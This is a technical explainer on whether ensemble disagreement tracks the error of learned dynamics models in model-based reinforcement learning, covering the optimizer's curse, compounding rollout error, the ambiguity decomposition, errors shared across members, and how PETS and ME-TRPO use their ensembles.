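# Ensemble disagreement as an estimate of world-model error in online model-based reinforcement learning

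## What is a learned dynamics model, and how does an agent exploit its errors?

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model that predicts how its environment responds to its actions, then uses the predictions to decide how to act. This appeals to people who build robots because real trials are slow and break things, while predictions take only computer time. But the predictions are always somewhat wrong, and an agent that searches hard for good behaviour inside a wrong model tends to find behaviour that works only in that model. A common defence is to train several models on the same task and distrust them wherever their predictions differ. Experiments are needed to determine how closely these differences follow the actual error.

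### The parts and the loop

At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$, such as the joint angles and velocities of a legged robot. The agent takes an action $a$, such as a set of motor torques, and receives a reward $r$, a numerical score for that step. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action given the state, and its value $J$ is its average return.

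A dynamics model is a learned function that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. Learning it is ordinary curve fitting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes the task as approximating the true transition function from recorded triples of state, action and next state. An agent that works from camera images usually also needs an encoder that compresses each image and a reward predictor. A dynamics model together with these parts is a world model.

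In online learning, the agent repeats four steps. It acts in the real environment for a while, stores what happened, refits the model to everything stored so far, and improves its behaviour inside the model.

An agent can use the model to improve its behavior in two main ways. The first is model predictive control, in which the agent plans at every real time step. It proposes many action sequences, runs each through the model, and picks the one with the highest total predicted reward. It then carries out only the first action, observes the new state, and searches again. The second is to train a policy on rollouts, which are sequences of predicted states made by feeding the model its own predictions. The agent treats these rollouts as real experience. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, traces this approach to Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton published in 1991. A planner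 encounters the model's errors in each new search but gets a real observation between searches, whereas a policy can adapt to the same error over thousands of updates before the agent acts in the environment again.

### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that all have a true return of exactly 0. The model's predicted return for each plan has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the model overrates a plan as often as it underrates one. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, which averages about 2.5, all of it error. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) puts the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 such draws at 5.015, and by symmetry the expected highest draw is half that.

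Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for business decisions, where a firm picks the project with the highest estimated value and is then disappointed on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. If A is the plan with the highest estimate and B is the plan that is truly best, then A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's. So A's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as B's. If the estimates are unbiased, B's error averages zero, so A's averages zero or more.

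The overestimate grows slowly as the agent searches more plans. It averages 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options, 1.54 for ten, 2.5 for 100, and a little under 4 for 10,000. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) notes that, for planners that work in a learned representation, it grows like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log L}$ for $L$ nearly tied candidates, where $\sigma$ is the size of the errors.

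The example is a worst case in two respects. Real plans differ in true value, and the more they differ, the less often an error changes which one the agent picks. Errors are also rarely independent. If the model overrates every plan by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and the agent loses nothing. This harmless error can be a large part of the total. In the models that *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* starts from, between 35% and 83% of the variance in the error of predicted plan cost came from an offset shared by every candidate plan from a given state. So even a perfect measure of a model's total error could be a poor guide to which plans the model overrates relative to the others.

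The source of the candidate plans also matters. *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes a test on AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, that compared plans from three sources, with eight plans per source, all run from the same 300 saved states. Plans generated using the goal had the least optimistic predictions and the best results when executed.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) shows more cleanly that search itself causes the damage. Its planner scores plans with a reward function learned from human preferences, and searching harder lowered the true return on all but one task. When the planner used the true reward instead, searching harder maintained or improved the return on all but one task. The errors in this experiment were in the reward predictor, not the dynamics model, but a planner that maximises predicted return cannot distinguish between the two.

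Model exploitation occurs when the optimiser settles on behaviour whose predicted return is high because the model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that $\pi$ earns more in the real environment while $\pi'$ earns more in the model. The paper proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, any reasonably rich set of policies contains such a pair unless the model and the real environment rank all the policies identically, or one of them rates all the policies equal. However, the difference in returns may be tiny, and the theorem shows only that such a pair exists, not that an optimiser will choose the worse policy.

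### Errors that grow along a rollout

A model that predicts one step accurately can be badly wrong after fifty, because each prediction becomes the input to the next and the model is soon working from states that are already slightly wrong. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calls this the compounding-error problem.

A rough bound shows the mechanism. Let $e_h$ be the distance between the predicted state and the real one after $h$ steps of the same actions. Suppose the model adds an error of at most $\eta$ at each step, and the environment stretches any existing gap between two states by at most a factor $K$ per step. Then

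$$e_{h+1} \le \eta + K e_h, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_h \le \eta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{h-1}).$$

After 50 steps, the gap is at most 50 times the one-step error if $K = 1$, but the limit rises to more than 1,100 times if $K = 1.1$. A walking robot is a difficult case because a centimetre can determine whether a foot catches a step or misses it. When $K$ is below 1, as with a pendulum coming to rest, earlier errors shrink with each step.

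Bhamidipaty and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about returns. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest distance, over all states and actions, between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones (total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1). If the effective planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, the model and the environment cannot rank two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. The largest margin this bound allows therefore grows with the square of the horizon, from $100\,\delta$ for 10 steps to $10{,}000\,\delta$ for 100 steps.

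Short rollouts are therefore an obvious remedy, and they seem to work. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) found that 200-step rollouts trained a worse policy than shorter ones, and that 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. With short rollouts on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a trained policy's returns in the model were highly correlated with its returns in the real environment, and the paper concluded that the policy may not have exploited the model at all. *Dream-MPC* (2026) similarly found little difference between predicted and actual returns for a planner on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. Each comparison covers only one task, but both are in tension with *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), which describes exploitation as typical. They also mean that an agent can do well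 with an ensemble for reasons unrelated to catching exploitation.

### Why the optimiser leaves the data

The bound above assumes that the error $\eta$ holds at the states the rollout passes through, but the training data may not include those states. Fitting keeps errors small within the data support, the region of states and actions that the data covers. Outside it the model extrapolates, and its errors can be large in either direction.

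The planner tends to pick plans with large errors, even if it has no preference for novelty. Suppose that 90 of the 100 plans in the earlier example stay in familiar states, with errors of standard deviation 0.1, while the other 10 reach unfamiliar states, with errors of standard deviation 2. All 100 are still worth 0. The highest predicted value will be about 0.25 among the familiar plans and about 3 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will almost always pick an unfamiliar plan.

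Experience with real robots is consistent with this. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) describes optimising over actions as finding the parts of the state space where the model is "erroneously optimistic", and reports that planning succeeded when the training data covered a particularly broad range of states and actions. But being far from the training data doesn't prove that search is harmful. On the one task in *Goodhart in the Planner* where harder search helped, most states were far from the data even before any search.

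An agent that learns online has a chance to discover its model's errors by acting on them. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can run by diving forward, the robot dives, falls, and records the fall. The next refit includes that data, so the prediction should improve. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset never tries the dive, so the error remains throughout training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine et al., 2020), a tutorial on that setting, explains that training queries the model at states the new policy would visit, while the data contains states visited by whatever policy collected it.

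Online correction also has limits. Each correction requires real actions, some of them damaging, and the optimiser then exploits the next error. The agent tries actions that the model overrates, and so collects the data that reveals the error, but it avoids actions that the model underrates and may never collect the data that would fix the error.

### Disagreement as a warning

To know in advance which predictions to distrust, an agent needs to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself. For example, a wheeled robot on loose gravel slips by a different amount each time it starts from the same spot with the same command, and more driving data won't make the slip predictable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or imperfect learning. If a robot has driven only on dry concrete, its model's predictions for ice are uncertain because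 it has no data about ice, and a few runs there would remove most of this uncertainty.

A single network can learn to output a variance along with its prediction, which captures random variation in outcomes, as on the gravel. But Chua and colleagues warn that this variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data, such as the ice, and an optimiser tends to choose those inputs.

One way to detect a learned dynamics model's errors is to train several models separately and assume that they are probably wrong where they disagree. Training leads the models to similar predictions on familiar inputs, but the data doesn't constrain their predictions on unfamiliar ones, so differences in their starting weights or training samples should make them disagree there.

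Ensemble disagreement was in use before deep learning. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) trained a committee of simple classifiers on the same data and requested labels for inputs that split the committee in half. The disagreement estimated how much a new label would teach, not the size of an error, and their analysis assumed that the learner could represent the true rule exactly. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) brought ensembles into modern practice as a measure of uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train several neural networks, five by default, each on the full dataset, and vary only the random initial weights and the order of the examples. The ensembles gave higher uncertainty on inputs from unfamiliar distributions, but they caution that it is "not obvious when and why" an ensemble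 should produce good uncertainty estimates.

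## When does disagreement between models equal their error?

An agent can compute how much its models disagree, but it needs to know how wrong they are. For squared error, the models' average error is exactly their disagreement plus the error they all share. The agent can't determine the size of this shared error from the predictions alone.

### Ways to measure disagreement

Suppose an ensemble has $N$ members, and for a given state and action, member $i$ predicts the next state as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. For example, if the state is only the position of a cart in metres, five members might predict means of 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1.

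The simplest measure is the standard deviation of the means. The average prediction $\bar\mu$ is 1.0 and the squared distances from it average 0.005, so the standard deviation is about 0.07. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compares this with several other measures that agents use. One is the largest difference between any two members, here 0.2. It depends only on the two most extreme members, so it tends to grow as the ensemble gets larger.

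Another measure includes the noise that each member predicts. If the agent picks a member at random and then draws a next state from that member's distribution, the variance of the result is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric estimate}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic estimate}}.$$

The mixture's total variance includes both the noise the members predict and an epistemic term, and only the epistemic term measures their disagreement. An agent that uses the total will treat the model as unreliable in a state where the members predict a lot of noise, even if their predictions are identical.

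Divergences compare whole distributions instead of their means. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution fits samples drawn from another. One measure of disagreement is the sum of the KL divergences from each member to the mixture of all members. Their average is the information gain that some exploring agents use as a reward. But in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) point out that this sum has no closed formula, which is a problem for an agent that needs it at every step of every rollout. They instead use the geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares members in pairs and has a closed formula. For two members that predict the same variance $\sigma^2$, it reduces to $(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2/8\sigma^2$.

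The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Here are the values for the five predictions above when every member predicts noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and when every member predicts 0.02:

| Measure | Predicted noise 0.2 | Predicted noise 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the means | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total variance | 0.045 | 0.0054 |
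| Average geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.04 | 3.9 |

Both columns have the same means, but lower predicted noise reduces the total variance and raises the divergence a hundredfold. A 20-centimetre gap between the models' means therefore gives a small divergence on loose gravel, where predicted noise is high, and a large one on a smooth track.

Lu and colleagues also describe two less direct measures. One takes the KL divergence between a randomly chosen member and a single normal distribution that summarises the others. The other samples a next state from one member, computes its log-likelihood under every member, and takes the variance of these values. Correlation with true error ranges from almost none for these two measures to fairly strong for the standard deviation. Some agents use a measure other than disagreement, such as the largest noise that any member predicts.

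When the state has many coordinates, agents usually sum the variances or take the length of the difference vector. Both measures depend on the units, so a velocity that ranges over hundreds will outweigh an angle that ranges over three unless the agent rescales both.

### The identity

Let $y$ be the true next state, or its mean if the environment is random. Each member's error splits into two parts:

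$$y-\mu_i = (y-\bar\mu) + (\bar\mu-\mu_i).$$

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is $2(y-\bar\mu)$ times the average of $\bar\mu-\mu_i$, which is zero by the definition of an average. So

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y-\mu_i)^2}_{\text{average error of the members}} = \underbrace{(y-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{error of their mean}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

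This identity holds for any set of numbers, however the members were trained. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1995) and notes that the disagreement term doesn't depend on $y$. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it for weighted averages too. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) explains that it is the bias-variance decomposition from statistics, applied to a finite set of models.

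The agent has the same five predictions, with a disagreement of 0.005, wherever the cart ends up. If it ends up at 1.02, the mean is off by 0.02. The members' average squared error is $0.0004 + 0.005 = 0.0054$, and disagreement accounts for 93% of it. If the cart hits a patch of ice and ends up at 2.0, the mean is off by 1.0. The average squared error is then $1 + 0.005 = 1.005$, and disagreement accounts for only 0.5% of it.

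Disagreement is therefore a lower bound on the members' average squared error. If the members disagree widely, their average error must be large, but if they agree, they may all be right or all be wrong in the same way. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) uses the two-model version of the identity to prove that separately trained models can come to agree, without assuming that either is accurate.

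Large disagreement doesn't show that the mean is wrong either, since the members' errors may cancel. If the agent predicts with the mean, only the mean's error matters, but if it picks one member at random, its expected squared error is the full left-hand side, which includes the disagreement. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, draw the same distinction between deploying one member and deploying the whole ensemble, and conclude that disagreement isn't inherently epistemic.

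Disagreement matches the error of the mean, apart from a known factor, if $y$ and the $\mu_i$ are independent draws from the same distribution with variance $v$, so that the truth behaves like one more member. The expected squared error of the mean is then $v(1+1/N)$, and the expected disagreement is $v(1-1/N)$. With five members, the error is on average 1.5 times the disagreement, and with 20 members it is about 1.1 times. An agent could correct for this factor. But the match holds only on average over many predictions, and it requires the members to be spread over the possibilities as widely as the truth is. Bayesian inference aims for this spread by starting from a prior distribution over possible models and narrowing it to those that remain plausible given the data. Ordinary training of several networks has no step that enforces it.

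Measuring disagreement with a divergence instead of the variance still leaves the bias unknown. Alamri and colleagues prove a similar decomposition for strictly proper losses, a broad class for which reporting the true distribution is the best strategy. Its terms are bias, disagreement and average noise. An agent can compute the disagreement and the noise from its models alone, but computing the bias requires the true distribution.

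### Spread where there is no data

We can work out exactly what an ensemble does away from its data when its members are linear models with more weights than data points, the case considered in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026). Each member predicts $x^\top w$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is the vector of weights. A set of true weights generates the labels without noise. Each member starts from random weights with mean 0 and standard deviation $\alpha$, and gradient descent adjusts them until the model fits the data exactly.

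Every gradient step is a combination of the training inputs, so training can move the weights only in directions that occur in the data. In all other directions, each member keeps its initial weights. The variance of the members' predictions at a query $x$ is therefore

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P x\rVert^2,$$

where $Px$ is the part of the query at right angles to every training input. The true weights don't appear in the formula.

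The smallest example has two weights and one data point. The true weights are 2 and 3, and the data point is at $(1,0)$, so its label is 2. Training brings the first weight to 2 in every member. The second weight keeps its initial value because the data point's second coordinate is zero. At the query $(0,1)$, each member therefore predicts its own initial second weight. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the predictions scatter around 0 with a spread of 0.1. The correct answer is 3, so the error is about 3, thirty times the spread. If the true second weight were 0 instead, the spread would still be 0.1, but the mean would be almost correct. If $\alpha$ were 10, the spread would be 10 in both cases.

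Young checked the formula on models with 60 weights and 20 data points, using ensembles of 256 members. The formula predicted the measured variance with a median error of 1.9% as the initialisation scale varied by a factor of several hundred.

This result is worse for calibration, the match between the size of the stated uncertainty and the size of the errors, than for ranking predictions by reliability. In the example, the query $(5,0)$ has no spread and no error, while $(0,2)$ has twice the spread and twice the error of $(0,1)$. Young also considers random true weights with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. The correct variance is then $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$, so the ensemble's variance is wrong by the same factor, $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, at every query. An agent could still use the ensemble to sort predictions from most to least reliable, but it would need to know $\tau$ to stop rollouts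 when the spread exceeds a fixed threshold.

Even the ranking holds only on average over possible true weights. Suppose we add a third weight whose true value is 0, and the data point is at $(1,0,0)$. The queries $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ both have a spread of 0.1, but the error is 3 at the first and 0 at the second.

Few of the theorem's assumptions hold for a practical dynamics model. Neural networks aren't linear, and their hidden layers change during training, so the directions that count as outside the data change too. Real data is noisy, and training often stops before the fit is exact. Many networks also train with weight decay, which pulls unused weights towards zero and so reduces disagreement without any new evidence. An online agent keeps adding data, so it may eventually have more data points than weights. A designer also can't simply increase $\alpha$ in a deep network, because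 the initial weights also affect how the network trains and generalises, as *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) points out.

The formula shows that independent random initializations and a perfect fit to the data aren't enough to guarantee that the spread tracks the error, though it doesn't predict what a deep ensemble will do.

Some evidence from trained networks also suggests that disagreement is a weaker sign of unfamiliar inputs than it seems. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) found that when the average uncertainty of the single models was held fixed, the variance of deep ensembles was no higher on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Exact Bayesian inference did give higher variance on the unfamiliar data. Those ensembles were classifiers, which can each show uncertainty by spreading probability over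 several classes. A dynamics model that predicts only a mean can't do this, so disagreement may add more information.

### Errors that all members share

Anything the ensemble members have in common can cause shared error. Members that differ only in their initial weights and the order of their data have almost everything in common.

- **Limited capacity.** A network may be too small to represent the true dynamics. More data then makes the members agree on the best fit available, which is still wrong. In a test in *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), an ensemble and a Gaussian process (a Bayesian method of curve fitting) both learned from a large dataset whose true function lay outside what they assumed possible, and both ended up highly confident and wrong.
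- **A common architecture.** Networks of the same design tend to extrapolate in similar ways. If the training data contains only balls rolling across open floor, every member may predict that a ball continues in a straight line through a wall.
- **Missing inputs.** Suppose a delivery robot carries a light or a heavy load on each trip, and no sensor records which. After many trips, every member predicts the same average acceleration. On any one trip that average is consistently too high or too low, but the members agree on it.
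- **Biased data.** If the logging software drops the last second before each fall, every member learns that a leaning robot recovers.

Young proves a more general version of the point about missing inputs. If training finds the best prediction that the inputs allow, the disagreement goes to zero, but the uncertainty about the hidden fact doesn't change. In an experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, the disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

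Training can add a shared error even when the network is large enough. Large networks can in principle represent almost any function, but regularisation, which favours simpler fits, still biases what they learn from finite data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) emphasise this case in *Position* for that reason. Their example is a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where the data has almost no noise, and varies slowly on the right, where the data is noisy. A deep ensemble smoothed over the oscillations. Its members agreed there, so the epistemic estimate was low. The aleatoric estimate was too high because it included each network's systematic error as well as the noise.

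*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to ensembles. It finds that they capture the epistemic uncertainty that comes from randomness in the optimisation, which seems to be the largest part. But its measure of total epistemic uncertainty includes only variation between possible models, so it leaves out any error they all share.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimated the size of the shared part for language models, using a version of the identity for log loss. It divided each model's avoidable loss into a "visible" part, which shows up as disagreement, and an "invisible" part, which remains after combining the members. Both parts shrank as the models grew, but the invisible part shrank faster. In one family whose members differed only in their random seed, the fitted trends imply that a tenfold increase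 in size cuts the visible part by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%.

Disagreement accounts for a larger share of the error as networks grow. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how inherently unpredictable text is. Dynamics models may also behave differently. But the trend makes sense if much of the shared error comes from limited capacity.

### When the model is too small

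Frauenknecht and colleagues' agent treats agreement between networks as a sign of accuracy, on the explicit assumption that each network has enough capacity to model the environment. Many methods make this assumption without stating it. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, tested what happens when it fails. They call the problem model inadequacy, meaning that no setting of the model's weights reproduces the true dynamics.

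The first test was a curve-fitting problem with no agent. The target was $y = x + \sin(4x) + \sin(13x)$, and the networks learned from 5,000 points drawn uniformly at random from an interval of length 3. With so many points, a lack of data could hardly explain an error inside the interval. The networks came in three shapes: three hidden layers of 64 units, one hidden layer of 2,048 units, and one hidden layer of 64 units.

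The deepest network fitted the curve well, and an ensemble of ten such networks had the desired low variance inside the interval and high variance outside it. Networks of the other two shapes didn't fit the curve everywhere, and the variance of their ensembles didn't indicate where inside the interval they were wrong. Three related methods also missed these errors. A learned variance, meaning a second output trained to predict the size of the network's errors, did show them. The results were similar across learning rates and the five runs per setting.

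Limited capacity may not fully explain the medium network's failure. A layer of 2,048 units should be able to fit a curve with about six fast waves, so training probably contributed too. That would make the failure closer to the training bias that Jiménez and colleagues describe. The effect on the agent is the same in both cases, because the ensemble members fail alike.

The second test used Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum. The agent was based on DQN, a model-free method that learns the value of each action with a neural network. It also used a learned dynamics model to predict a few steps ahead, and used the predicted outcomes to update its value estimates. Abbas and colleagues varied only the size of the dynamics model, which had one hidden layer of 128, 64, 16 or 4 units, and ran each size 30 times. The two larger models could speed up learning compared with plain DQN, but the two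 smaller ones could damage it badly.

The agent then used the model selectively. It computed value estimates from rollouts of one to four steps and weighted each in proportion to $e^{-u_h/\tau}$, where $u_h$ is the total uncertainty over the first $h$ steps and $\tau$ (here a sensitivity setting, unrelated to Young's $\tau$) was 0.1. With the learned variance as the uncertainty, the agent learned faster than plain DQN at all four model sizes, including the two that had previously done harm. In a separate check, training the model with the learned-variance loss wasn't enough on its own; the agent also had to use the variance to weight the rollouts.

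When the agent used the variance of a five-member ensemble as its measure of uncertainty, it did about as well early in training, but its performance consistently collapsed later. Abbas and colleagues, who report this result for the model with four hidden units, presume that the members had converged to similar, incorrect predictions.

They trained an ensemble of 20 four-unit networks, each with its own learned variance, and measured how well each kind of variance correlated with the true squared error as the agent learned. The correlation weakened over time for the ensemble variance and strengthened for the learned variance. The combined variance, the total variance of the mixture, correlated with the error better than either throughout.

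As an online agent collects more data, the errors that disagreement can reveal shrink, while the errors from limited model capacity remain. The agent comes to trust the model more as disagreement reveals a smaller share of the model's remaining error.

But these experiments are a narrow test. Four hidden units is far fewer than usual, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that networks of reasonable size can easily represent Acrobot. They also measured the correlations on transitions from the agent's stored experience, which the model trains on. Ensembles should be most useful outside the region that data covers, and there they did better in the curve-fitting test as long as the network was large enough.

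### Remedies and what they assume

A larger network is the most direct remedy for limited capacity, but it takes more computation. Another remedy is to combine disagreement with learned variance. The two have complementary weaknesses because learned variance can reveal systematic errors where there is data but, as Chua and colleagues warned, is arbitrary elsewhere. Jiménez and colleagues object that learned variance mixes systematic error with real noise. This is a problem for an agent that needs to find where more data would help, but not for one that only needs to avoid unreliable predictions.

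Bootstrapping trains each member on a different random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, so each member misses roughly a third of the points. The members' disagreement then reflects uncertainty about which data the agent happened to collect, as well as the randomness of training. The method assumes that these samples differ from each other in much the same way as fresh datasets would. Osband and colleagues object that resampling can't produce variation that the data lacks. If an agent has never received a reward, every sample contains only zeros, and the members may all predict zero everywhere. In the linear example with one data point at $(1,0)$, every bootstrap sample is that same point, so the spread at $(0,1)$ stays at 0.1 and the error stays at 3.

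Osband and colleagues propose randomised prior functions to supply the missing variation. Each member gets a second network with random weights that never change. The member's prediction is the sum

$$f_k(x) + p_k(x),$$

where $p_k$ is the fixed network and $f_k$ is the trainable one. Training fits the sum to the data. Where there is data, $f_k$ learns to compensate for whatever $p_k$ outputs, so the members agree. Elsewhere nothing forces it to compensate, and the differences between the fixed networks remain.

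For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this method gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. The proof requires adding noise of the right size to the labels, drawing the fixed functions from the prior, and penalising large weights in the trainable part. In the two-weight example, the penalty keeps the trainable second weight at zero, so the spread at $(0,1)$ comes entirely from the prior. A prior standard deviation of 3 gives a spread of 3, which matches an error of 3.

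But the designer had to choose that 3. The prior's scale replaces $\alpha$ in Young's formula, with the advantage that changing it doesn't alter the trainable network's starting weights. If the scale is wrong, the uncertainty is still wrong by the same factor. There is no proof that the method is exact for deep networks, and Osband and colleagues tested it on networks that predict values, not next states. They also assume that the networks have enough capacity to fit the data. Abbas and colleagues tried randomised priors on the curve-fitting problem, with and without bootstrapping, and these also failed to detect the errors of the smaller networks.

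Varying the architecture addresses shared error more directly, because it can turn some of that error into disagreement. In the cart example, the cart ends up at 2.0 while five members predict values near 1.0. Adding a sixth member with a different design that predicts 1.9 raises the standard deviation of the predictions from 0.07 to 0.34 and moves the mean a little closer to the truth. This works only if the designs fail in different ways and are about equally accurate. If the cart had ended up at 1.02, the same sixth member would have caused a false alarm and made the mean less accurate.

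Ensemble members also need separate training histories. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that language models branched from a shared, partly trained model disagree less the later they branch. Sharing network layers between members to save computation may similarly reduce disagreement in dynamics models.

None of these methods can recover an input that no sensor records, or correct data that is wrong in the same way for every ensemble member. Only comparing predictions with real outcomes can reveal the resulting errors, and an online agent can do this only in the states it visits.

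## How do PETS, ME-TRPO and MBPO use their ensembles?

Many later agents build on PETS, ME-TRPO and MBPO, which date from 2018 and 2019. PETS plans with an ensemble of dynamics models, while ME-TRPO and MBPO use an ensemble to generate training data for a policy. All three either average over the members or pick members at random. In their basic versions, none subtracts disagreement from the predicted reward, so a plan can be chosen even if the members' predictions for it differ widely.

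### PETS

Chua and colleagues introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) in 2018. Its dynamics model consists of five neural networks, each trained on its own bootstrap sample. Each network predicts a normal distribution for the next state, with a mean and a variance for every coordinate, and is trained to maximize the likelihood of the recorded next states.

The networks predict the change in state rather than the next state. They take each angle as a sine and a cosine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree give almost the same input. Chua and colleagues found that the predicted variance occasionally fell to zero or became very large on unfamiliar states, so PETS keeps it within the range that the network produces on the training data.

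The agent collects its first trial of data with random actions. Before each later trial, it trains the ensemble on all the data so far. At every time step of the trial, it uses model predictive control as follows:

1. It samples a batch of candidate action sequences.
2. For each sequence, it makes 20 copies of the current state, known as particles, and moves each one through the sequence. At every step, one member predicts a distribution for the particle's next state, and the agent draws the next state from it.
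3. It scores the sequence by its total reward, averaged over the 20 particles.
4. It samples a new batch that resembles the best-scoring sequences and scores that too, repeating this several times.
5. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence and records what happens.

With $P$ particles and a planning horizon of $T$ steps, the score of a sequence is

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\;\sum_{h=0}^{T} r\big(s^{(i)}_{t+h},\,a_{t+h}\big),$$

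where $t$ is the current time step and $s^{(i)}_{t+h}$ is the state of particle $i$ after $h$ imagined steps. The designer supplies the reward function $r$, and the agent learns only the dynamics.

Step 2 has two versions. In TS1, the agent picks a new member at random for each particle at every time step, while in TS∞ each particle keeps the same member for the whole sequence. Suppose a cart moves in a straight line, and the five members predict speeds of 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1 metres per second. After ten one-second steps, the TS∞ particles lie between 9 and 11 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Under TS1, the fast and slow predictions partly cancel, and the standard deviation is only 0.22. The spread grows in proportion to the number of time steps under TS∞, but in proportion to its square root under TS1. A real cart follows the same physics from one second to the next, so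 TS∞ represents the agent's uncertainty about those physics more accurately.

TS∞ also lets the agent separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The variance among particles that share a member, averaged over members, estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance between the members' averages estimates the epistemic part. PETS uses neither estimate in its score. Chua and colleagues suggest that the epistemic part could direct exploration, but leave this for future work.

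The choice between these versions made little difference. Chua and colleagues also tried following only the mean prediction, and redrawing the particles at each step from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. They found that the type of model affected final performance more than how uncertainty was passed forward.

Steps 1 and 4 make up the cross-entropy method (CEM), a general optimisation procedure. *MBRL-Lib* (Pineda, Amos and colleagues, 2021), which presents a software library for model-based reinforcement learning, defines CEM as a loop that draws candidates from a distribution, keeps the best few, and refits the distribution to them. CEM then returns either the mean of the final distribution or the best candidate. Pineda and colleagues add that a mean over several top sequences is often better, because the single best one can overfit the model's idiosyncrasies, which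 is another instance of the optimizer's curse.

Chua and colleagues chose CEM after comparing it with random search on Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. CEM drew five rounds of 500 candidates, random search drew 2,500 at once, and CEM earned significantly more reward. Both used the simulator itself as the model, which isolates the quality of the search but leaves no model errors for the planner to exploit. The test therefore can't show how much of CEM's advantage would remain with a learned model.

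Disagreement can still affect a PETS plan indirectly. The further ahead the planner looks, the more the particles spread out, and the less their average reward depends on the later actions. Chua and colleagues argue that the planner then effectively ignores whatever it can't predict. They found that PETS tolerated overly long planning horizons, while planners with deterministic predictions did poorly. This effect gives the distant parts of all plans similar predicted rewards, but it doesn't make the agent avoid plans with uncertain outcomes.

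Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: balancing a pole on a cart, reaching with a robot arm, pushing an object with a robot arm, and running with the two-legged Half Cheetah. PETS learned all four within 100 trials or 100,000 time steps (for Half Cheetah, 100,000 steps are about 17 minutes of simulated time). On Half Cheetah, it needed 8 times fewer samples than soft actor-critic (SAC) and 125 times fewer than proximal policy optimization (PPO), two leading model-free methods of the time. The learning curves show the highest reward so far in each run, averaged over ten runs, so they can't show a policy getting worse.

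### ME-TRPO

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, train a policy using an ensemble of deterministic models. Each model predicts a single next state, with no variance. All the models train on the same data and differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training examples. As in PETS, the designer supplies the reward function.

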